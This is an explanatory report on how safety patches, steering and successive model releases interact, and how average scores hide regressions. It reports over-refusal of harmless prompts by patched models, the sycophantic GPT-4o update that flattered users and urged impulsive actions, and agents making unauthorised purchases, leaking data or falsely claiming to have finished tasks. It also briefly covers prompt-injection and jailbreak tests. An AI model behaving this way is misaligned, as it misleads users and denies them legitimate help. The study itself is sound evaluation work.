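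Choosing which version of a model to keep can also mean trading one goal against another. SafeLoRA adjusts a fine-tuning update to preserve the original safety training. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and school maths, the safest version had a harm rate of 2.5% and an accuracy of 49.7%. Another version from the same set of runs had a harm rate of 3.2% and an accuracy of 67.8%, so choosing on safety alone would give up 18 points of accuracy to lower the measured harm rate by 0.7 points.

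## What do safety patches damage, and do separate fixes combine?

Retraining takes time, and a vendor may need to fix a dangerous failure within days, long before the next major version. The safety patch can be a learned prefix, a steering direction or a few extra lines in the system prompt. Users keep finding new failures, so patches tend to accumulate and can become a set that nobody designed as a whole.

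### A patch made of 50 vectors

Arif and colleagues propose a learned prefix with about 200,000 adjustable numbers. Its file is 4.7 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for Llama-2-7B. They train the prefix in two stages, first to imitate a safer reference model and then with DPO. Imitation alone left toxicity close to its original level, while DPO alone lowered it but made the text much less fluent. For the DPO stage, they discarded pairs in which the reference answer was unsafe or only slightly safer.

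They trained a separate patch for each of three risks. The next table gives some of the results; lower is better throughout.

| Measure | Model | No patch | Patch | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one toxic answer in 25 | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| The same | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Sentences with gendered words (explicit bias) | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 1% | 0% |
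| The same | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Imbalance between male and female words in the model's predictions (implicit bias, 0 to 1) | Llama-2-7B | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| The same | Vicuna-13B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Mistral-7B | 70% | 0% | 0% |

These are large gains for such a small file, but the bias results are uneven. Vicuna-13B stopped writing gendered words, while its underlying preference between them hardly changed. The neutral wording may also make the model's continuations too alike, which neither measure captures. In two printed examples, the patched Vicuna-7B continued a sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting. It described both as "very social and outgoing" and then went on in almost the same words, though two chosen examples can't show how common this is.

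The toxicity patch left general knowledge nearly intact in both Llama models, but Aya-23-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. Its accuracy on computer security, one of the test's 57 subjects, fell from 66% to 52%. The patched models gave no unsafe answers to harmful requests, but a model that refused every request would also score 0%, and Arif and colleagues did not check whether the patched models still answered harmless ones.

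### Damage close to the repair

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of damage. The researchers first looked for failures to repair, since a prompt that a model already refuses needs no patch. They selected 15,314 harmful prompts from 37 public datasets and gave them to eight open models. A classifier, WildGuard, identified 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the user asked. An AI judge then ranked each model's answers by harmfulness, comparing them in pairs. The researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50, for a total of 400 confirmed failures.

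For each failure, another language model writes 29 similar prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful intent but change the wording, language, punctuation or spelling. Five are harmless requests with the same structure, and five are harmless questions that use the same dangerous words. If the failure was a request to make a pistol fire silently, a prompt with the same structure might be about making a bicycle run quietly, and one with the same words might be about how the law treats pistol silencers.

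The correction score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts, including the original, that the patched model refuses. The preservation score is the share of the ten harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse. Canesse and colleagues used both scores to test four steering methods as patches. AST adds a refusal direction to every prompt, while CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust the steering to each prompt. Here are the results for two of the models, in per cent.

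| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: correction | Preservation | MMLU | Gemma-3-4B: correction | Preservation | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |

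On Llama, CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.07 points and preservation by 26.3 points. Someone who tested the repaired model only with attack prompts and MMLU would find it much safer with its abilities intact, and would miss that it now refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts near the repaired failures.

General scores don't show this for two reasons. A robustness score such as the attack success rate uses only harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure unnecessary refusals. A broad test of ability does use harmless prompts, but few of them resemble the repaired failure. If 2% of a benchmark's prompts did, a 26-point loss on those would lower the total by 0.02 × 26, or about half a point. The local test, in turn, can fail to show a broad loss of ability. On Gemma, AlphaSteer lost only 4 points of preservation but 10 points on MMLU.

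The harmless prompts are deliberately difficult, so the preservation score doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would be refused. The ranking of methods also doesn't carry over reliably to other models. AST reduced preservation the most on all four smaller models, but on the much larger Llama-4-Scout it kept a score of 94.5%, while AlphaSteer's fell to 74.8%. AST also corrected less on that model, at 62.5% compared with AlphaSteer's 79.7%.

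Canesse and colleagues applied one steering method at a time, so their results cover only the side effects of individual methods. They leave to future work whether many fixes interfere with each other and whether refusals of harmless requests build up as fixes are combined.

### Do the learned patches combine?

Arif and colleagues describe their patches as "composable". To test this, they attached the toxicity patch and the bias patch to Llama-2-7B one after the other, with a separator between them. They scored each patch alone and both together on both risks. With the unpatched model, this gives the four configurations needed to calculate an interaction. They left the harmful-request patch out of this test. Lower scores are again better.

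| Patches, in order | Toxicity | Explicit bias | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.340 | 0.701 |
| Toxicity | 0.052 | 0.304 | 0.362 |
| Bias | 0.053 | 0.008 | 0.486 |
| Toxicity, then bias | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.477 |
| Bias, then toxicity | 0.056 | 0.280 | 0.659 |
| One patch trained on both risks | 0.111 | 0.124 | 0.252 |

Neither patch alone worsened the problem the other was meant to fix. The bias patch even reduced toxicity as much as the toxicity patch did, perhaps because both push the model towards bland text.

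The combination is less successful. Alone, the two patches lower implicit bias by 0.339 and 0.215. If those effects added up, the bundle would score 0.147. With the bias patch first it scores 0.659, so the interaction is +0.512, which is unfavourable because lower scores are better. In the other order it is +0.330. (The toxicity column can't be read this way, because either patch removes nearly all the toxicity and leaves little for the other to do.)

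The bundle with the bias patch first is better than the unpatched model on every measure, and Arif and colleagues describe it that way. But for a customer who already had the bias patch, adding the toxicity patch would raise explicit bias from 0.008 to 0.280 and implicit bias from 0.486 to 0.659, and leave toxicity slightly higher.

The order probably matters because the model processes its input from left to right, so it processes the second patch in the context of the first, but not the reverse. During training, each patch sat directly before the user's text, but when the two are combined, only the second does. The explicit bias results fit this explanation, since in both orders the score is close to what the second patch reaches alone. The implicit bias score with the bias patch first, 0.659, does not fit, because it is far from either patch's own result.

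The losses were larger with three risks. In a separate experiment, unpatched Llama-2-7B gave at least one toxic answer to all 120 test prompts, and a toxicity patch reduced the share of such prompts to 43%. Arif and colleagues then added protection against bias and harmful requests in two ways. The share rose to 85% when they trained the same prefix further, and to 93% when they froze each earlier patch and added a new one. These combined patches lost 74% and 88% of the original toxicity gain, respectively. Both still scored better than the unpatched model on all three risks, and safe answers to harmful requests rose from 10% to 94% and 100%.

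Averaging three separately trained patches into one removed almost all the benefit, leaving a toxic rate of 99% and a safe-answer rate of 8%. Arif and colleagues call the 8% worse than the 10% with no patch, but with 77 prompts the difference is only one or two answers. They conclude from these experiments that current methods can't add new protections while keeping all the old ones. A customer can attach several patch files at once, but the patches' gains don't reliably survive being combined.

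### Why the order matters

Kolbeinsson and colleagues had earlier examined order much more widely, in 417 combinations of methods for editing facts, removing hazardous knowledge and compressing a model. Compression stores the parameters less precisely or sets some of them to zero. It isn't a safety fix, but most deployed models are compressed, so safety fixes have to keep working after it.

They measured two things. Let s₁₂ be the score, between 0 and 1, after applying intervention 1 and then intervention 2, and s₂₁ the score in the opposite order. Then

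order-free error = 1 − max(s₁₂, s₂₁),

order sensitivity = |s₁₂ − s₂₁|.

The first measures how far the better order falls short of a perfect score, and the second measures how much the score depends on which order is chosen. When the researchers varied the strength of an intervention, they used the areas above and between the corresponding curves instead of single scores.

Order sensitivity is closely related to the interaction. The scores of the original model and of each intervention alone are the same in both orders, so they cancel when one interaction is subtracted from the other:

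I₁₂ − I₂₁ = s₁₂ − s₂₁.

An order sensitivity of zero means that two interventions interact the same way whichever is applied first. They could still badly damage each other, as long as the damage is equal in both orders.

In the experiments on Llama-3-8B, edits made with one editing method (LoRA) and combined with one compression method (GPTQ) scored 0.58 in the better order and 0.21 in the worse one (an order-free error of 0.42 and an order sensitivity of 0.37). MMLU accuracy differed by only 0.01 between the two orders, so a general test would have shown almost no difference.

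The removal of hazardous knowledge could also depend on the order of the steps. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested models with multiple-choice questions about biological and cyber hazards, where guessing would score 25%. The model answered about 28% correctly when they applied a removal method called gradient difference before light pruning with SparseGPT, and about 50% when they pruned first. With another removal method, RMU, order changed the score by only two points under the same pruning. Order also mattered much less for RMU when it was combined with factual edits.

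The best order depended on the compression method. Editing first worked better with GPTQ, while compressing first worked better with AWQ. In either order, the second intervention computes its change on a model that the first has already altered, usually without any constraint to preserve the first one's effect.

### Two defences tested alone and in both orders

Meng and colleagues extended the question to fixes that all serve safety, privacy or fairness. They tested 144 ordered pairs of defences, applying each pair in both orders to the same starting model. The score after the first step of each order is the score of that defence alone, so their results also contain the four configurations.

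The table uses two of the researchers' defences. DPO is applied here to safety, and NPO makes a model less likely to reproduce private data. For the private data, they first taught every model facts about invented authors. The privacy score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of these facts the model can still reproduce.

| Defences, in order | Gemma-2-2B: harmful answers | Privacy risk | Llama-3.2-1B: harmful answers | Privacy risk |
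|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 0.98 | 65.4% | 0.70 |
| DPO | 40.5% | 0.98 | 46.7% | 0.70 |
| NPO | 80.8% | 0.03 | 54.2% | 0.07 |
| DPO, then NPO | 51.9% | 0.05 | 51.0% | 0.06 |
| NPO, then DPO | 60.8% | 0.03 | 25.9% | 0.07 |

On Gemma, DPO followed by NPO improves both scores. The rate of harmful answers falls by 5 points and the privacy risk nearly disappears, so even a developer who published both results would report two gains. But NPO raises the rate of harmful answers by 24 points when used alone and by 11 points when applied after DPO. The combined result hides this damage because DPO first lowers the rate by 16 points. The researchers also scored each defence alone, so this compensation within a category is measured rather than inferred.

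Reversing the order instead lets a gain in one category hide a loss in another. The final model gives harmful answers 60.8% of the time, more than the original, but the average of the two risks still falls from 0.78 to 0.32 because privacy improves so much.

On Llama, each defence alone makes the model safer. Applying NPO second, as in the run described earlier, produces an unfavourable interaction of 15 points. Applying it first produces a favourable interaction of about 10 points, and the pair makes the model safer than either defence does alone. The privacy results are nearly the same in both orders, so they don't show that the order matters.

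A 24-point change is much too large to be sampling noise, given 404 safety prompts and three sampled answers to each. But there was only one training run per pair, so a repeat could give a different effect. At least one of the six starting models had also failed on each prompt, so the rates of harmful answers are higher than they would be on an unselected set.

Across models, CAT, a safety defence that trains the model against small disturbances of its input, weakened the earlier fairness protection in all 12 runs that applied it after a fairness fix, undoing between 19% and 72% of the earlier gain. These runs account for 12 of the 30 conflicts among the 48 pairs that began with fairness. CAT used a learning rate 200 times that of DPO, so it may simply have changed the models more.

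To look for a mechanism, Meng and colleagues studied 11 selected pairs. They measured how far the first defence moved the activations along a direction linked to its target risk, and how far the second moved them along the same direction. Writing a and b for those two movements, summed over prompts and layers, their measure is

C = Σab / Σa².

A value of −1 would mean that the second defence reversed the first one's movement. C was negative in all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened and positive in the other three. But the size of C was a poor predictor of how much protection was lost. One pair with a C of only −0.05 lost 70% of the first defence's gain, while another with −1.32 lost less than 5%.

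The researchers also tested penalising changes that push back along those directions. In six conflicts, the penalty eliminated the loss of earlier protection and kept about 97% or more of the second defence's gain. This is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than the correlation, but the researchers chose the six cases from pairs they had already analysed.

### How far does the software comparison go?

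Arif and colleagues compare safety patches to software patches. The comparison holds for how the patches are delivered but is weaker for their effects. A programmer can often confine a repair to one function that the rest of the program uses only through a defined interface. A learned prefix can influence every word the model writes afterwards, and the parameters that NPO changes to remove private data also help produce refusals. In ten of Meng and colleagues' 11 cases, both defences relied on changes in at least one common layer. In the remaining case they had no layer in common, but the second defence still undid half of the first one's gain.

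Defences that run as separate programs can conflict too. *DefenseComposer* (2026) examines stacks of defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. In a stack of four, 30 of the 38 failures on harmless tasks came from accumulated blocks or from one defence causing refusals or rewrites later in the stack. For example, one defence could corrupt file identifiers, and another could remove boundary markers that a third had added. Adapters that preserved the necessary information between defences raised the success rate on harmless tasks from 5% to 35%.

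Such conflicts can also go unnoticed. *The Price of Safety* (2026) wrapped four defences around an AI agent's memory, and one of them could no longer reach the stored data, so it failed on every question. The program crashed, which revealed the fault, and it was repaired before the reported runs. The paper warns that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system, whose success rate has to be estimated again.

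*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) predicts a conflict when one defence depends on a weakness that another removes. For example, some watermarks rely on a model's susceptibility to planted training data, which a defence against data poisoning is meant to reduce.

The important difference is how easily engineers can find and control the place where fixes interact. *DefenseComposer* recommends that each adapter specify which fields it may change and which values it must leave intact. Activations have no labelled fields, and the directions that Meng and colleagues protect are only estimates of what matters. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) aims for something closer to a specification, with proofs that an edit had its intended effect and limits on the damage to unrelated skills. A limit proved for one edit would not automatically cover a second, because the second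 acts on a model that the first has already changed.

Regression testing carries over from software. Each time a vendor adds a patch, it can rerun the tests for all earlier patches and compare the results with those of the model just before the new patch, without having to test every combination. For the bias patch followed by the toxicity patch, that comparison would have shown explicit bias rising from 0.008 to 0.280, while a comparison with the unpatched model shows an improvement.

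## Have released models improved overall while getting worse in some categories?

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, which researchers can retrain and inspect. Evidence about commercial models comes mainly from the companies that sell them. These companies publish accounts of failures, as well as system cards, which report the results of testing a new model. Many system cards compare the new model with its predecessors category by category. This can show that one category got worse while the average held steady or rose, but it seldom shows why. A new model can differ from the last one in its data, training and safeguards at once, and outsiders can't test those changes separately.

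### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changes the models in ChatGPT between major releases, and made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how teams often test many small adjustments to the training separately, combine those that pass some tests into one updated model, and then evaluate that model for launch.

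On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a ChatGPT update that combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the combined model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI treated this as a possible safety problem because people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

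The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the dilution of older rewards described earlier. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no weights or scores, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

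The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those for the old model. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results against the testers' concerns, and it launched the model.

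OpenAI says that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy. Sycophancy may even have raised the model's results in those tests. If users give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, a more agreeable model earns more reward in training and also does better in an A/B test, so the test can't catch the error in the training signal.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it first added another patch on top of the faulty bundle by changing the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

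The case is neither masking across categories nor compensation within one. Nobody had scored sycophancy, so its weight in the decision was effectively zero, and OpenAI describes changes that may all have pushed the same way. (The nearest thing to compensation came before the update, when the primary reward was restraining the tendency.)

Two explanations remain, both involving sycophancy, which was not measured. Several changes may each have increased it too little for anyone to notice, and those increases added up. Or the changes may have had a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. Nobody can tell which without sycophancy scores for each change alone.

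OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability and personality issues block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models before release, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. A sycophancy test would catch a repeat of this failure, but hands-on testing and early volunteers matter more for catching new kinds of failure, because they can reveal behaviour that nobody has thought to score.

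### Nine categories in four models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores for four successive models in nine categories of disallowed content. The prompts represent difficult conversations from real use, and each score is the percentage of answers that don't break OpenAI's policies. The last row, added here, is the simple average of the nine scores.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
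|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Harassment | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| Violence | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
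| Mean | 89.3 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 91.8 |

The mean score barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, going from 93.7 to 93.6, but some category scores changed more. The violence score fell by 4.6 points and the harassment score by 2.0, while the self-harm score rose by 2.6 and three other categories also improved. In total, the gains add up to 6.7 points and the losses to 7.7. GPT-5.4 broke the policy on 16.9% of the violence prompts, compared with 12.3% for GPT-5.2, an increase of over a third. On the self-harm prompts, the failure rate fell from 3.9% to 1.3%.

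Seven weeks before that table appeared, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had summarised the same comparison as generally on par, with statistically significant improvements on self-harm and nonviolent illicit activity. In the April figures, the improvement on nonviolent illicit activity is 0.7 points, far smaller than the fall on violence, which the summary omits. The summary could still be statistically sound, because a small change can be significant in a category with many prompts, while a larger change may not be in a category with few. Readers can't check this because the April table gives no sample sizes.

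The mean score rises by 2.5 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, with the largest gain, 11.6 points, in harassment. But extremism falls from 100.0 to 92.5, and sexual content falls by 0.8 points. The lowest category score rises from 70.6 to 82.2, so a check on the weakest category would also pass. As with K-Steering and SafeSteer, the largest loss is in a category where the earlier model was strongest, partly because a category that starts at 100 can only stay there or fall.

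Whether GPT-5.5 counts as an improvement depends on the baseline. It scores better overall than GPT-5.1, but its mean is 1.8 points lower than that of GPT-5.4, its immediate predecessor, and it is worse in six of the nine categories. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as on par and notes that most of the regressions are not statistically significant, which suggests that at least one is. A company that moved its product straight from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 would record an improvement and miss the recent decline.

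Two problems limit what these scores show. A score of 92.5% on extremism could mean 3 failures in 40 prompts or 300 in 4,000, and the first would be weak evidence of any change. The hate score for GPT-5.5 is also a grading artefact, which OpenAI traced to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. Without the hate category, the models' means are 90.3, 93.8, 93.5 and 92.4. The gain since GPT-5.1 shrinks to about 2 points and the latest decline to 1.1, but the pattern remains.

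The prompts also come from cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. This makes failures look more common than they are in ordinary use, and it can make a new model look better than it should compared with the models whose failures supplied the prompts. The scores for older models come from their latest versions, which may differ from what users had at launch because a model can change while keeping its name. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had released only in September.

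The main limitation is that the table compares four successive models, which is not a controlled test of combined fixes. It can establish that results in a category changed, but not that the training that improved results on self-harm also worsened them on violence. The two changes may have had separate causes.

Narrower scores in these cards can hide similar trade-offs. On the Consensus version of HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 94.5%. Yet OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 was worse at asking for details when information might be missing. It made up for this by being more precise when it had enough information and by answering more simply. On prompt injection, GPT-5.4 improved against attacks through email but did slightly worse against attacks through function calls.

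### A loss that a system prompt makes up for

The system cards of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, come closer to a controlled test because they report scores for many of the same models with and without one safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, covers two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

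Anthropic tested the models both on claude.ai, its consumer service, and through its API, which other companies' software uses. A long system prompt precedes every conversation on claude.ai, while the API tests used no system prompt. In one test, another model followed a script by Anthropic's policy experts to play a user who talks about suicide or self-harm over several turns. The score is the percentage of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

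| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 (±9) | 82 (±8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70 (±13) | not offered |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 (±10) | 85 (±7) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54 (±14) | not offered |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58 (±14) | 96 (±6) |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders. Fable 5 scored 16 points lower than Sonnet 4.6 without the prompt but 14 points higher on claude.ai. Whether Fable 5 is the safer model for someone in distress therefore depends on which product that person is using.

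Here the system prompt compensates for a regression within the same category. Anthropic measured this, since the API column in effect shows the results without the system prompt. The evidence for the regression itself is weaker. Anthropic reports a fall from 70 for Mythos Preview to 54 for the new model, but the margins of error overlap, and a 14-point margin implies a sample of about 50 conversations if it is a conventional 95% interval. The experts who read the transcripts supported the finding, judging Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

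Their review also found that some responses within this category improved while others got worse. Mythos 5 was better at responding to hopelessness. Mythos Preview had sometimes agreed with statements such as "nothing will change", whereas Mythos 5 more reliably acknowledged the person's experience without endorsing the belief. But Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. Clinicians dispute this practice, and research has not shown that it reduces the urge. Mythos 5 was also more likely to introduce a diagnosis, such as depression, that the user hadn't mentioned.

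The shorter tests don't show this loss. When Anthropic scored single answers to single requests, Mythos 5 did slightly better on self-harm than Mythos Preview, at 99.67% compared with 99.60%, and the overall rate of harmless answers across 16 policy areas rose from 95.86% to 97.09%. Even a breakdown of single-answer scores by category would still have shown self-harm as unchanged or improved.

Before the release, Anthropic rewrote parts of the claude.ai prompt to address the behaviours its experts had found. With the new wording, the model suggested substitutes and used diagnostic labels less often, and its tendency to validate users' reasons for avoiding help was partly reduced. The changes had less effect on answers that described self-harm as an effective way of coping. A model can therefore score 96% and still have a known weakness that the prompt only partly corrects.

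A system prompt can have side effects too. In long conversations, Sonnet 4.6 scored 8 points higher on self-harm on claude.ai, which has a system prompt, than on the API without one, but its child safety score was 7 points lower, at 85% instead of 92%. The mean of the two scores was half a point higher with the prompt, although Anthropic warns against comparing these categories because their grading rules differ, which is also a reason not to average them. The loss on child safety was specific to Sonnet 4.6, since Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both improved in that category with the prompt. However, Fable 5 refused more harmless requests with the prompt, 0.49% instead of 0.01%.

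The same card contains an offset unrelated to the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic gave its coding tool, Claude Code, 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate or ambiguous ones, ten times each. Mythos Preview refused 95.41% of the malicious requests and helped with 91.12% of the others. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% and helped with 99.64%. The equally weighted mean of the two rates rises by 1.7 points, but the share of malicious requests that the model didn't refuse roughly doubles, from 4.6% to 9.8%. A developer might accept that trade, but couldn't detect it from the mean alone.

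### Users who don't get the prompt

Anthropic says in its summary that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely fixed the problems with self-harm and child safety. That holds for people who use claude.ai, but many others use the model through a product built on the API, such as a tutoring service or a companionship app, whose developer uses a different system prompt or none. For them, the relevant starting point is 58%, meaning that 42 of 100 test conversations contained at least one inappropriate response, compared with 4 of 100 on claude.ai.

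Neither figure estimates how often real users receive a bad answer, because the simulated users in Anthropic's tests try to steer the conversation towards harm and few commercial products run without instructions. A product's own prompt could lead to better answers than an empty one, or to worse answers, for instance if it tells the model to stay in character as a devoted friend. Nobody can infer such a prompt's effect from the two configurations that Anthropic tested.

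Anthropic encourages developers to apply comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. It describes its claude.ai prompt as public, so developers can copy the relevant passages, but the 96% figure applies to the whole prompt on one service. A short general instruction may be a poor substitute, as it was when Arif and colleagues tried one on much older models.

Some of the claude.ai prompt is simple information. In the United States, the NEDA helpline for eating disorders no longer operates, and the prompt directs the model to a different one. Anthropic notes that without this instruction, the model may still refer people to the discontinued line. An app's developer would have no reason to suspect this from a good overall score or from trying the model on claude.ai.

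People who use Claude without the claude.ai prompt may also be more vulnerable on average. Claude.ai is for adults only, and companies that serve minors build their own products. Anthropic's policies require those companies to adopt additional safeguards, which have to provide the protection that the prompt gives adults on claude.ai.

When a prompt compensates for a model's weakness, that fix is also easy to undo. Anthropic updates its prompts on a different schedule from its models and describes the June results as a snapshot. Deleting a passage that looked redundant could bring the old behaviour back, as with fix B in the invented example. Anthropic treats the prompt as a stopgap and says it is working on the same problems in training.

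### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

By September, the gap between the two ways of using the model had widened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives these results as percentages. The first two rows are for single requests and the last two are for long conversations.

| Test | Fable 5, API | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5, claude.ai | Fable 5.1, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
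| Harmful requests, all areas | 96.94 | 94.67 | 99.54 | 99.53 |
| Disordered eating | 97.88 | 95.69 | 99.64 | 99.43 |
| Child safety | 88 | 84 | 98 | 100 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 58 | 60 | 100 | 94 |

On claude.ai, the overall rate of harmful answers is practically the same for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On the API, it rises from 3.06% to 5.33%. A harmful request was about 7 times as likely to get a harmful answer on the API as on claude.ai with Fable 5, and about 11 times as likely with Fable 5.1. Anyone who looked only at the claude.ai results would conclude that nothing had changed and miss that the model had come to depend more on its prompt.

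The self-harm scores in the last row show the opposite pattern, with Fable 5.1 scoring slightly higher than Fable 5 without the prompt and slightly lower with it. Both differences and the drop in child safety are within the margins of error, so the overall API decline is the best-supported result in the table.

Anthropic traced most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Claude Opus 5, another recent model, to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Typically, Fable 5.1 refused a request and then gave too much related detail. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and Anthropic says it grades this test strictly on purpose, so part of the regression concerns where to draw the line between reducing harm and enabling it. In long conversations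 without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

Fable 5's claude.ai results improved between the June and September cards, from 98.51% to 99.54% on harmful requests and from 96% to 100% on self-harm, although the model was the same. Its API scores on those tests were identical in both cards. A better prompt or better safeguards around the unchanged model could explain this, but Anthropic attributes differences between its cards to routine updates of the evaluations. Fable 5.1's 94% on self-harm is 2 points below Fable 5's score in the June card but 6 points below its score in the September card.

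In Anthropic's broader audit of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what users or the developer want, Mythos 5.1 did better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. It cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

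OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the clearest example in these records of a mean that hides a loss, because it includes confidence intervals. OpenAI tested several models against a fixed set of jailbreaks. The scores are the percentage of attacks each model resisted, and the mean was again added for this report.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 |
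| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 |
| Mean | 28.2 | 29.0 | 96.0 |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the mean rises by 0.8 points, while resistance to high-risk biology attacks falls by half. The 95% intervals for that category don't overlap (8.3 to 14.9 for the older model and 3.6 to 8.1 for the newer), and neither do those for the gain on severe violence, so noise probably doesn't explain either change. The selection of attacks is a more serious concern, because OpenAI generated them with other models instructed to break its past models, and the set may contain more attacks suited to one model than to the other.

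GPT-6 Astra then improves on GPT-5.6 Sol by at least 32 points in all five categories. The card contains several other overall improvements with no loss in any category. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of safety for users under 18 and in all three simulations of long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI also reports that Astra became both safer on harmful requests and less prone to refuse harmless ones. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol also improved in all six categories for younger users.

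OpenAI says Astra performs on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations for disallowed content, but "on par" allows for small drops. Astra's hate score on images fell, though OpenAI says the change is not statistically significant. In a separate test of cybersecurity requests from real chats, the safety score fell from 98.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.0% for Astra and 95.7% for GPT-6 Sol. Neither drop is large, but Astra's means the failure rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

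Astra also depends less on its instructions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI placed both models in simulated workplaces, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0% and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%. Someone who deployed GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy would therefore lose most of its apparent safety, as with Fable 5 on self-harm, whereas Astra would lose little. With the policy, Astra's unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruptions from 0.0% to 0.3%, increases small enough to be noise.

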